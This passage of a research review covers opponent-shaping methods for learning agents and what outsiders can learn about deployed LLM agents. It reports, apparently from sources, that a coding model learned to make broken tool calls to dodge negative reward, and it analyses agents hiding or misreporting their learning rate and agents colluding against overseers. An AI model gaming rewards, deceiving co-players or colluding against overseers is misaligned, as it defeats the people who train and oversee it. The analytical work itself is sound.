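The agent adds the shaping term to its ordinary advantage and runs a standard learning algorithm on the combined advantage, A₁(t) + βγ × (the inner sum) × A₂(t). Suppose β = 0.5, γ = 0.9, and cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for the co-player. If the inner sum is +2, the combined advantage is −1 + 1.8 = +0.8, so the agent learns to cooperate in that situation. If the inner sum is −2, the combined advantage is −2.8, so the agent learns not to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, Duque and colleagues' agents learned a policy close to tit-for-tat.

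They also proved that LOLA's shaping term can be written as a similar product of advantages. The proof requires encoding the co-player's policy so that the gradients for different actions and situations have length one and are at right angles to each other. This encoding removes the ambiguity about step sizes. For a general neural network, the exact LOLA update still depends on the weights.

Advantage Alignment uses A₂ but not the co-player's parameters, and it doesn't differentiate through the co-player's learning. The published algorithm estimates A₂ with a separate network trained on the co-player's rewards, which gives the agent an information advantage. Duque and colleagues therefore made both players' valuations public in a negotiation game where each player normally knows only its own valuations of the items. They explained that their agents would otherwise have had an unfair edge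 over the ordinary learners used for comparison.

### Shaping beliefs

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) doesn't use the co-player's reward either. Its method, D-BOS, applies to games with hidden roles, such as Avalon, where two spies try to pass as loyal members of a group of five. The agent tracks what each co-player believes about the agent's role and differentiates through how its own actions change that belief.

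The co-player updates its beliefs using Bayes' rule. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is a spy, then sees the agent do something that spies do 60% of the time and loyal players do 30% of the time. Its belief that the agent is a spy rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3), or 67%. If spies did it 40% of the time, the belief would rise to 57%. A spy can therefore calculate how changing its policy would affect suspicion. It learns from its own rewards which of the co-player's beliefs help it, so it doesn't need to know what the co-player wants.

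But the co-player now has to know that spies have changed how they play. If its idea of spies is outdated, its belief will still rise to 67%, instead of 57%, when it sees the action. This requirement was easy to meet in the experiments because all agents shared one policy network, which gave the action probabilities for every role.

The best version of D-BOS won 56% of its Avalon games, compared with 34% for an ordinary learner. That version used a learned estimate of what each co-player thought the agent could see. Versions that used the agent's own view instead won between 36% and 42%. The gains in two other games were small relative to the variation between runs. In one of them, looking five belief updates ahead did worse than looking three ahead, which fits a proof in the paper that the bound on the error grows with the number of updates. The researchers tested D-BOS only with co-players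 that had trained alongside it. The method also shapes what co-players infer during a game, not how they change their weights between games.

### Learning to shape by trial and error

M-FOS, which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, has no formula for the co-player's learning at all. It treats a co-player that is learning as an environment and learns by trial and error how to act in it:

1. Start a new co-player with random parameters.
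2. Play an episode of the game.
3. Let the co-player update its parameters by its own learning rule, while M-FOS chooses the policy that it will play next.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of episodes and add up M-FOS's rewards.
5. Adjust M-FOS to make high totals more likely, then discard the co-player and start again.

One pass through these steps is a trial. Because M-FOS learns from the total over the whole trial, it can accept early losses to influence how the co-player behaves many updates later, whereas LOLA looks only one update ahead. M-FOS also doesn't need the co-player's rewards, learning rule or any derivative of its updates.

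In the prisoner's dilemma and the other small games, however, M-FOS could observe the co-player's current policy as action probabilities after every update. It used this information to exploit LOLA, as described earlier, and to outscore a naive learner, averaging −0.51 per round to the naive learner's −2.14. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the naive learner was cooperating, then alternated between defection and something close to extortion, which makes cooperation the co-player's best reply while keeping most of the gain. The naive learner adjusted too slowly to protect itself.

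A co-player can shape an agent, and badly exploit it, without access to its weights. In the Coin Game, M-FOS observed only the effects of its co-player's actions, yet it scored 44.26 against an ordinary learner, which scored −24.62. Two ordinary learners playing each other averaged 4.25 each.

Khan and colleagues simplified M-FOS into Shaper and tested it in larger games. M-FOS uses one network to play and another to decide how to play next, while Shaper does both with a single network with memory. Shaper's weights change only between trials, but its memory lasts for the whole trial, so it can respond to what happened earlier in an episode and to how the co-player has changed since the trial began.

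Shaper made both agents better off in one game but exploited its co-player in another, so successful shaping doesn't imply reciprocity. In a grid-world version of the prisoner's dilemma, Shaper scored an average of 22.44 per episode and its naive co-player 21.49, compared with 5.56 each for a baseline of naive learners. In the Coin Game, Shaper averaged 4.63 and its co-player −3.35.

### The cost of practice

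M-FOS and Shaper don't need access to the co-player's learning rule because they can run it repeatedly. In the small games, M-FOS trained on batches of 4,096 learning runs with 100 updates each, or about 410,000 co-player updates per batch. Khan and colleagues found that only evolutionary search worked well in their longest games. This search tests many randomly altered copies of the shaping agent, so each improvement takes many trials.

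The agent must also be able to restart the co-player. In each trial, the agent sees where one way of behaving leads. To compare that with another way, it needs a similar co-player that hasn't been through the first trial. A real co-player learns from each attempt and can't be returned to an earlier state unless someone has saved a copy.

Anyone who can restart a co-player and train it thousands of times effectively has a runnable copy of its learning system, including its reward function, which is far more than black-box access. Lu and colleagues were right that M-FOS needs no white-box access to the co-player's learning algorithm, but training M-FOS still relied on the experimenters having that algorithm.

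Shaper may also need more information about the co-player's experience than its own games provide. Its naive co-players learned from many games in parallel, so an agent that remembers only one of them misses some of what determines the next update. Khan and colleagues therefore let Shaper average its memory across all the games. They found that averaging helped M-FOS in some environments but usually wasn't essential for Shaper. However, the parallel games in their experiments were all with the same shaping agent, while a deployed co-player might learn mostly from games with other agents.

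If an agent can't practise on its real co-player, it can practise on stand-ins. Choosing the stand-ins still requires an assumption about the co-player's learning rule. An agent that has practised only on naive learners may be unable to influence another kind of learner.

Timing can also matter. In the game of chicken, LOLA tends to commit to going straight after a single update. M-FOS normally had to start each trial with a random policy, and it averaged −0.94 against LOLA's 0.87. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS learn its opening policy, it averaged 0.5 and LOLA averaged −1.5. An agent that meets a co-player partway through the co-player's learning may have missed the best time to influence it.

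### Training and deployment

An agent may need much less information after training than during it. Tit-for-tat, for example, requires only the co-player's last move, however much information an agent used to learn it. A developer that trains an agent against copies of that agent has white-box access to every co-player in training, and can then deploy the finished policy without that access.

Aghajohari et al. and Duque et al. evaluated their agents by freezing the trained policies and pairing them with other agents. In Commons Harvest, a game in which seven agents share apple bushes that die if overharvested, five copies of a frozen Advantage Alignment policy played alongside two agents that overharvested. The policy scored 1.63 on a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a trained exploiter scores 1. No other method scored above 0.94.

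These tests show that a reciprocal or restrained policy can work without further access. They don't show that it can shape an unfamiliar co-player, because the policies it met were also fixed. A frozen policy can still influence a co-player that is learning, as tit-for-tat does, but it can't develop a new way to shape that co-player. A gradient-based agent would have to keep training to do that, and would need its usual inputs again. Shaper can adapt through its memory alone, provided the co-player learns roughly as Shaper's training partners did.

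The table separates what each method needs in training from what it needs to keep adapting its shaping to a new co-player in deployment. It includes COALA-PG (the learning-aware policy gradient of Meulemans and colleagues) and in-context co-player inference (2026), which likewise avoid differentiating through the co-player's learning. Researchers have since applied Advantage Alignment and model-free shaping to language models, with the same basic requirements.

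| Method | Training: co-player's parameters | Training: co-player's reward or advantages | Training: co-player's learning rule | Training: repeated access to a learning co-player | Deployment: to adapt to a new co-player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | True values | Reward | Assumes a naive gradient step | No restarts | All the training inputs again |
| LOLA with opponent modelling | Estimated from actions | Reward | Assumes a naive gradient step | No restarts, but enough play to refit the model | Observed actions, reward and an assumed step |
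| POLA with opponent modelling | Any model that matches behaviour | Reward | Assumes a step limited by change in behaviour | No restarts, but very many games between updates | Observed actions, reward and a simulator |
| LOQA | None | Action values, or rewards to estimate them | Assumes a softmax over action values | No restarts | Action values or rewards, and further training |
| Advantage Alignment | None | Advantages, estimated from rewards | Assumes a return-maximiser that uses a softmax | No restarts | Rewards, and further training |
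| D-BOS | None, but an estimate of beliefs | None | Assumes Bayes' rule | No restarts, but joint training | A co-player that knows how each role plays |
| M-FOS | Current policy in small games, none in the Coin Game | None | None, but must be able to run it | Many restarted trials | The same observations, and a co-player that learns like those in training |
| Shaper | None | None | None, but must be able to run it | Many restarted trials | Memory of past episodes, and a co-player that learns like those in training |
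| COALA-PG | None | None | None, but must be able to run it | Many restarted trials | Memory of past episodes, and a co-player that learns like those in training |
| In-context co-player inference | None | None | None | Many episodes with a varied pool of co-players | Memory of the current episode, and a co-player similar to those in the pool |

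## What outsiders can know about deployed AI agents

Suppose a company wants its purchasing agent to shape a supplier's sales agent. To use LOLA, the company would need the sales agent's parameters, reward, learning rule and step size. In late 2026, it could get few of these if the supplier uses an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and almost none if the supplier uses a closed model. It might not even know which model the sales agent runs on.

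### Recognising the co-player

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used AI agents as of the end of 2025. For 21 of them, the researchers found no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI. Six identified themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser does. Only ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signed its web requests, which lets websites verify where the requests came from.

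If a co-player has no stable identity, an agent can't recognize it from one week to the next, so the agent can't tell whether the co-player has learned anything in between.

The underlying model is easier to guess, because nearly all 30 agents rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents may know little more about each other than a shared model family or company. An outsider who guesses correctly can rent the same model and test it, but can't see its weights or the supplier's instructions.

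### Weights are only part of the policy

For a language-model agent, the parameters in LOLA's formula are the model's weights, and many models' weights are public. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the four highest-scoring models on one capability index on 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four were open-weight. In August, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were open-weight. OpenRouter passes requests to many companies' models, but it handles only part of all traffic.

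An agent's weights alone don't determine how it acts. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) write an agent's policy as π_θ(· | c), where θ is the weights and c is the context, meaning everything the model reads before it acts, such as instructions, tool descriptions and memories. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, streams of related tasks, such as fixing bugs in one code library or repairing queries to one database. With no memory of earlier tasks, the model succeeded 28.8% of the time. With records of its own earlier attempts in the context, it succeeded up to 49.4% of the time using the same weights.

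A shaping agent has to compute its derivatives for the co-player's actual context, so it needs the prompt and the memory as well as the weights. These are usually private. Staufer and colleagues classed 23 of the 30 agents they reviewed as fully closed products. The developers of the other seven had published the software around the model, but each customer's instructions and data remain hidden.

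Many companies lack white-box access even to their own agents. HubSpot's agent builder, for example, runs only on OpenAI models, which the businesses using it can't inspect. Those businesses couldn't run LOLA against any co-player, because LOLA differentiates with respect to the agent's own parameters as well as the co-player's.

### Rewards and training

Rewards are harder to find out than weights, because developers can release a model without revealing how they trained it. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open-weight releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data.

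*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data and computing power were among the topics they disclosed least about. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged 30, so releasing weights didn't guarantee a good score.

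Part of the fall in scores reflects changes to the indicators, several of which the researchers made harder to meet. But companies also cooperated less. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, scored zero on basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture.

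Some information now goes only to selected recipients. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes voluntary commitments and recent laws as increasingly focused on private disclosure. This may help a regulator but not another company's agent.

Even a fully published training reward might not be the V₂ that LOLA needs. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, the co-player learned from the payoffs of the game it was playing. The model behind a sales agent learned mostly from other tasks, and the supplier's profit may appear only in the agent's instructions. If nobody trains the model on its negotiations, the supplier's goals affect what the agent does now but not how its weights will change.

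Some agents have a written target for each task. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a feature that lets a customer write a rubric for success. A separate grader checks the agent's work against the rubric and sends it back if it falls short. The rubric works much like a reward within the task, but a company using an agent to negotiate has little reason to show the rubric to the other side.

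### Whether an encounter changes the weights

An agent can shape its co-player's next update only if that update uses data from their encounters. Updates to closed models that agents reach through the developer's programming interface (API) normally don't use such data. Anthropic does not by default train on inputs or outputs from its commercial products, although it may if a customer submits feedback or opts in, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. OpenAI has the same default for its API and business products, according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. Anthropic does train on chats and coding sessions from its consumer products if the user allows it, according to its consumer policy, which has the same title as the commercial one.

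So a negotiation between two companies' agents will usually leave both sets of weights unchanged. A developer may later replace its model with a version that negotiates differently, but the earlier negotiation won't have caused the difference. Each agent is like the proposer that has stopped learning in the ultimatum example.

A company that runs an open-weight model itself can retrain it on its negotiations at any time without telling anyone, so an outsider can't assume either that such an agent is fixed or that it is learning.

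Composer, a coding model from the programming-tool company Cursor, is a documented exception among commercial products. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how Cursor trains the model on users' reactions. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, and updates all the weights. It then tests the new version and deploys it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours. For Tab, its code-completion model, Cursor reported needing 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a version and collect the data for the next step.

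Composer resembles the learning co-player that LOLA assumes, but predicting its next update would be difficult even with a description of its reward. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid a negative reward. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it didn't write. The engineers hadn't foreseen either behaviour and changed the reward each time, so an outsider who still had the old reward would have mispredicted the updates that followed.

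The outsider would also supply very little of the training data. In the ultimatum example with η = 0.1, the naive gradient is +1 and the shaping term is −3.2 multiplied by the responder's share of the proposer's training games. Refusing unfair offers therefore benefits the responder only if it supplies more than about 31% of those games. No ordinary user supplies close to that share of a training set with billions of tokens.

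The share could be higher for versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations, which Jackson and colleagues are exploring, because each would learn from a narrower range of interactions. If many copies of one model treated a co-player in the same way, their combined share could also be large, even if each copy contributed almost nothing. The developer of a widely used model therefore has more scope for this kind of shaping than any single customer.

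### Learning with fixed weights

An agent with fixed weights can still learn by storing what happened and reading it later. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents kept notes on whether their work succeeded and on corrections they received afterwards. With this memory, Mistral Large succeeded 2.6 times as often on single attempts as it did with a fixed collection of reference documents. *RIZZ* (2026) took a similar approach to models available only through an API, where customers often can't update the weights. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better with RIZZ than without memory across four benchmarks.

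Mirtaheri and colleagues compared learning through weight updates with learning through memory. Adding weight updates to their best memory method raised the success rate only from 49.4% to 51.6%. However, they tested one small model on tasks without a strategic co-player. They also cite another 2026 comparison in which weight updates worked better than memory on an adversarial instruction-following task.

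Commercial agents already learn in this way. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and reorganises its memory. Customers can have the changes made automatically or approve them first. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, the process can read up to 100 sessions and builds a new memory while leaving the original intact.

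Agents with memory can learn from their encounters, so other agents may be able to shape them. But LOLA assumes that a co-player learns by taking gradient steps, whereas these agents learn by storing text, without a gradient step on their weights. There is therefore no step size to estimate, and a small change in the shaping agent's behaviour may leave the stored text unchanged or alter it completely. Model-free shaping suits these agents better because it doesn't need a derivative of the co-player's update.

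What such an agent learns from an encounter depends on which records it keeps. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested one rule that drops the oldest records when the memory is full and another that stops adding new ones. Under the second rule, encounters after the memory fills have no lasting effect. They also tested a rule that stores only successful attempts. A sales agent with that rule would keep no record of a deal that collapsed because the buyer retaliated, so it couldn't learn from the retaliation. An outsider would need to know which rule the agent used, and developers rarely publish this for a particular customer's agent.

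### The cost of second derivatives

An agent with all the necessary information would still have to do the calculation. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) calls LOLA impractical for language models because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters. The mixed derivative, ∇₁∇₂V₂, had 25 entries for two policies of five numbers each. For two models with 2 billion parameters each, it would have 4 × 10¹⁸ entries, which would take up 8 million terabytes at two bytes each.

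A program doesn't have to store all of these entries, however. The shaping term uses only the product of the mixed derivative and ∇₂V₁. If the agent first calculates ∇₂V₁ and then treats it as a fixed list of numbers, v, the shaping term (apart from the learning rates) becomes

∇₁(v · ∇₂V₂).

This is the gradient of a single number. Given a differentiable formula for V₂, standard software can calculate this gradient with a few times the computation of an ordinary one. The computation then grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so the quadratic figure overstates the problem.

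Noise is a bigger obstacle, because the agent has to estimate the derivatives from sampled negotiations. Foerster and colleagues used thousands of episodes per batch even for policies with only five parameters, and an episode between language models can be a long conversation. The agent also has to backpropagate through the co-player's model, which may belong to someone else.

Researchers usually train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leave the rest of the model fixed. With a million trainable weights per agent, the full mixed derivative would take 2 terabytes, which is large but possible to store. Adapters don't remove the sampling noise or the need for access to the co-player.

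Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment because it needs no second derivatives. Their agents trained against current and earlier copies of themselves, so the co-player's advantages were available during training.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* used model-free shaping instead. Both agents were versions of a 2-billion-parameter model, each action was a single token, and each trial had five episodes. All training ran on one graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory. Simulated shaping is therefore feasible for small models in simple games, but the researchers controlled both agents.

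### Where access is realistic

| Co-player | Weights | Prompt and memory | Reward | Learning rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy in simulated training | Known | Known | Known | Known, and the developer can restart it |
| The same company's agent, on a model it runs itself | Known | Known | Known for any training it does | Known |
| The same company's agent, on a rented closed model | Hidden | Known | Original training hidden, own rubric known | Weights normally fixed, memory rule at least partly known |
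| Another company's agent, on an open-weight model | Original weights public, later training may be private | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Another company's agent, on a closed model | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Provider's default public, memory rule hidden |

Companies can learn a lot about their own agents even when they rent the model. Anthropic's developer tools show what each agent in a group did, in what order and why. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories as files that developers can export and manage. A company could save a copy of an agent's memory, let another agent practise against it, then restore the copy and repeat. The opponent-shaping methods M-FOS and Shaper need such restarts, which a rival normally can't perform.

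White-box access is easiest to get when two agents work for the same company, but shaping is least necessary there because the company can train both to maximise their combined reward, an option that Piche and colleagues also considered. White-box shaping is more useful when one company's agents represent clients with different interests, or when a developer trains copies of an agent against each other to prepare them for dealing with unfamiliar agents.

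An outsider can also practise against a substitute for the deployed agent. A buyer could rent the model the supplier probably uses, guess the agent's prompt and memory, and rehearse the negotiation thousands of times. This might prepare the buyer's agent well for a typical sales agent, but how well it worked against the supplier's agent would depend on how accurate the guesses were.

### What a company could prove

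A company might be willing to prove something about its agent without handing over the weights. It can do this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights without disclosing them. It can then use a proof of inference to show that those weights produced a particular answer.

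These proofs are slow because they require computationally intensive cryptography for every step of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical overhead at a factor of 1,000 or more. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately and in parallel, but it reports proof sizes only for layers up to 768 numbers wide, far narrower than those of large models.

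Anchuri and colleagues' method checks only a sample of the model's calculation. The company commits to all the intermediate values, and the checker follows random paths from the output back to the input, testing each value along the way. This takes milliseconds. The method can detect the use of a substantially different model, but it doesn't guarantee that every step was correct, and it reveals some of the model's internal values.

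A proof of inference could show that a co-player still had the same weights as last week, and so hadn't learned by changing them. The proof would also have to cover the prompt and memory to show that the agent hadn't changed in other ways. A zero-knowledge proof would not make LOLA possible, because it hides the weights LOLA needs. The co-player could in principle calculate the derivatives itself and prove the result, but it would then have to prove a backward pass, the step that makes proofs of training so computationally demanding.

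*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids that work by proving how well a trained model performs instead of how it was trained. The company commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the test texts, so it can't adapt the model to the test. The auditor can also choose the measure, which in a prisoner's dilemma could be the model's loss on the word "cooperate" after a given history. If that word is a single token, a proved loss of 0.105 would mean the model cooperates with probability e^(−0.105), or about 0.9. A few such proofs could certify that a model reciprocates, but only with the auditor's prompts and until the next update.

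Proving how a model was trained would come closest to certifying its learning rule. Liang and colleagues cite Kaizen, a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step for a small image classifier. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take about 104 days. The proof would also cover only past training, so to make the next update predictable, the company would have to commit to a learning rule in advance and keep proving that it had followed it.

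In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, an alternative that needs less computation. The trainer saves intermediate versions of the model, and a verifier reruns some of the steps between them. The verifier needs the weights and the data, so this method gives a third party white-box access. Rui Zhang and colleagues soon showed that a dishonest trainer could forge such a record with less work than real training.

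Trusted hardware could certify much more, including the training program, the reward function and the memory rule. Some processors can run a program in isolation and sign a statement identifying the code they loaded, and Nvidia has offered this feature on AI chips since its H100. But someone still has to examine the code to know what it does, and whoever checks the statement has to trust the chip. Researchers have repeatedly extracted signing keys from such processors, and a rival that owns the machine would have ample opportunity to try.

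| Method | Shaping input it could certify | Cost and model size |
|---|---|---|
| Full proof of inference (zkLLM) | Parameters unchanged, but not their values | About 15 minutes per proof at 13 billion parameters |
| Sampled check (Anchuri and colleagues) | The same, with a weaker guarantee | Milliseconds, with tests on a 7-billion-parameter model |
| Proof of performance (Liang and colleagues) | Current behaviour on chosen texts | 131 seconds at 13 billion parameters, for the main operations only |
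| Proof of training steps (Kaizen) | Learning rule and step size of past updates | About 15 minutes per step for a small image classifier |
| Proof-of-learning | Learning rule and step size of past updates, to a verifier with full access | Rerunning a sample of the training steps |
| Trusted hardware | Potentially reward, learning rule, prompt and memory | Usually close to normal speed |

### Reasons to hide or misreport

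A company that could prove how its agent learns might prefer not to, because the agent may earn more when its opponent is misinformed. In the ultimatum game, a proposer that learns by naive steps with η = 0.1 ends up with $5 per game against a LOLA responder that knows this. If the responder believed that η was only 0.01, it would learn to accept unfair offers, and the proposer would end up with $8. The proposer would also get $8 if it misled the responder into believing that the proposer had stopped learning, or that the proposer kept its share even when the responder refused.

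The responder could detect a false learning rate by watching how the proposer's offers change. Starting from p = q = 0.5, one update with η = 0.1 raises the probability of a fair offer to 0.60, whereas the claimed rate of 0.01 would raise it to 0.51. But the responder sees only individual offers, so it would need about 120 from the updated policy before the gap was twice the standard error of its estimate. If the proposer updates again before making that many offers, or deals with the responder only occasionally, the false rate could go undetected for a long time.

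If an agent can easily prove whether it is still learning, staying silent may not hide the answer. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 that when sellers can prove the quality of their goods, buyers assume the worst about a seller that offers no proof. In the ultimatum game, a proposer fixed on unfair offers would gain by proving that it can't learn. A responder could then infer that a proposer without such a proof was probably still learning, and refuse its unfair offers. This inference is weaker when proofs are hard to produce, because a proposer that can't learn may choose not to produce one.

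An agent can also benefit from revealing how it learns. In the prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner did better against a LOLA agent than against another naive learner, but M-FOS exploited the naive learner. Whether disclosure helps therefore depends on what the co-player does with the information, which an agent usually can't know in advance.

Third parties may have reasons to prevent disclosure. Duclaux and colleagues treat how much agents know about each other as something a system's designer can control, since AI agents that can cooperate can also collude against the people overseeing them. Two companies might both want their agents to share information that a regulator, or a customer of both, would prefer the agents not to have.

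An agent could limit the risk of exploitation by disclosing information only on certain conditions. In Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2022), each player submits a device that decides what the player does and whether to reveal its private information, depending on the other player's device. A proposer's device could reveal its learning rate only to a responder committed to accepting a split of $6 to $4. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that, under certain conditions, players can use these devices to reach efficient outcomes, where no one can do better without someone else doing worse, without a mediator. For this to work, each device must be able to check what the other will do with the information before releasing it.

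## Agents that can read each other's decision rules

If two companies solve the problem of proof and let their agents inspect each other's decision rules before playing, the agents can cooperate even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Neither agent has to learn or differentiate through anything.

Game theorists model this situation as a game in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other player's source code as input and then cooperates or defects. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz named the idea in 2004, although R. P. McAfee and J. V. Howard had already described its best-known example in the 1980s.

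### Cooperating with exact copies

CliqueBot is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses a prisoner's dilemma that gives each player 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both players submit CliqueBot, the programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player switches to a different program, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1.

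Defecting still earns one point more than cooperating if the co-player's action is fixed. But an owner who changes its program can also change the co-player's action, because that action depends on the program the co-player reads. Two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium, so the owners still need some reason to expect the better one.

CliqueBot is also fragile. Two copies defect against each other if one has an added comment, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) likens a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

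### Cooperating on a proof

Barasz and colleagues' alternative, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no other program can exploit FairBot.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this is harder to see. Each one's search seems to depend on the other's, so it looks as if both should fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two would do, and all of them got it wrong at first. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does.

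1. The second FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of A. So if A is provable, B is true.
2. In the same way, if B is provable, A is true.
3. So if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true. The proof system can establish this itself by reading the two programs.
4. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, covers exactly this case. If a system can prove that a statement is true provided it is provable, then the system can prove the statement.
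5. The system can therefore prove "A and B". Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

The argument depends on what each program tries to prove. Duclaux and colleagues' table of outcomes includes a mirror image of FairBot that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two of these programs defect against each other, although their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. Swapping cooperation and defection in the argument above shows that each proves that the other will defect.

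Barasz and colleagues worked with proof searches of unlimited length, which no computer can carry out. Critch proved that FairBot still cooperates with itself when it considers only proofs of up to k characters, provided k is large enough. The two programs can also differ, as long as each cooperates when it finds a suitable proof. Running the search would still be impractical, and Duclaux and colleagues determined what their programs do by proving theorems about them instead of running them.

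FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely gain an extra point by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by requiring a second proof, that the co-player would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it.

### Cooperating on a simulation

A program could also run the other program to see what it does. If both do this, each simulation starts another and neither program finishes. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld solved this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the co-player and copies the result. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, calls it εGroundedFairBot.

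When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations ends as soon as one of them cooperates outright. This takes 1/ε runs on average, or 100 runs when ε = 0.01. The program that simulated it copies its cooperation, and so on back to the start of the chain, so both players cooperate. Against an unconditional defector, the program cooperates only 1% of the time at that ε.

With more than two players, the chain of simulations can keep growing. In a three-player game, a program that simulates both of the others starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, which is more than one whenever ε is below a half.

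| Program | Exact copy | Same program, written differently | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| **FairBot** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| **PrudentBot** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| **εGroundedFairBot** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects with probability 1 − ε |

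### Seeing how an agent acts and how it learns

These programs use only the co-player's current decision rule. FairBot's code doesn't mention payoffs, so it works even if nobody knows what the co-player wants. It also doesn't need a learning rule or a step size.

Gradient-based shaping needs all of that. A program could simulate the co-player with just a copy of its weights, but a LOLA agent needs more because it tries to influence the co-player's next update.

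In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma where neither agent can predict the other, a LOLA agent learns to defect just as a naive learner does, even though it knows how its co-player learns. Its cooperation is worth a fixed amount to the co-player and doesn't change what the co-player gains by defecting, so the mixed derivative in the shaping term is zero. The shaping term can have an effect only if the agents can make their actions depend on each other, through memory of earlier rounds or through prediction.

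### Hutter's experiment

Hutter gave agents both kinds of transparency. They played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, updated their parameters, and played again. The payoffs were 30 each for mutual cooperation, 10 each for mutual defection, and 40 and 0 when only one agent defected. Each agent had four probabilities to learn:

- s, the probability of predicting the co-player before acting;
- u, the probability of cooperating when it acts without a prediction;
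- c, the probability of cooperating after it predicts cooperation;
- d, the probability of cooperating after it predicts defection.

To stop the agents from predicting each other forever, Hutter required each to answer independently with probability at least ε = 0.001, so s could not exceed 0.999. The available policies include εGroundedFairBot, which has s at its maximum, u and c at 1, and d at 0. A predicted action has much the same role here as the previous move in the iterated game.

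If w is an agent's overall probability of cooperating and w′ is its co-player's, then

w = (1 − s)u + s[c w′ + d(1 − w′)].

Hutter solved the two agents' equations together, so the learners had exact returns and gradients. All probabilities started close to one half. Each pair took 1,000 gradient steps with a learning rate of 1, and Hutter ran 100 pairs per setting.

Naive learners ended up defecting, even though they could predict each other and a cooperative policy was available. Hutter then started them close to εGroundedFairBot, with s, u and c at about 95% and d at about 5%. They cooperated at first, but cooperation began to decay after a few hundred steps. LOLA agents that started from the same point were still cooperating after 1,000 steps.

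The payoffs explain both results. An agent gains 30 when its co-player cooperates and loses 10 by cooperating itself. It therefore benefits from cooperating more only if the co-player matches more than a third of the increase. The formula gives the matching rate as the co-player's s(c − d). At the random start, c and d are about equal, so the rate is near zero and both agents drift towards defection.

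Near εGroundedFairBot the matching rate is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86, so an agent gains a lot by cooperating. A naive learner therefore cooperates more in every way it can, including by forgiving predicted defections and making fewer predictions. Both changes lower its own matching rate, and if that rate falls below a third, the co-player does better by defecting. The naive learner doesn't account for this, but a LOLA agent does through its shaping term.

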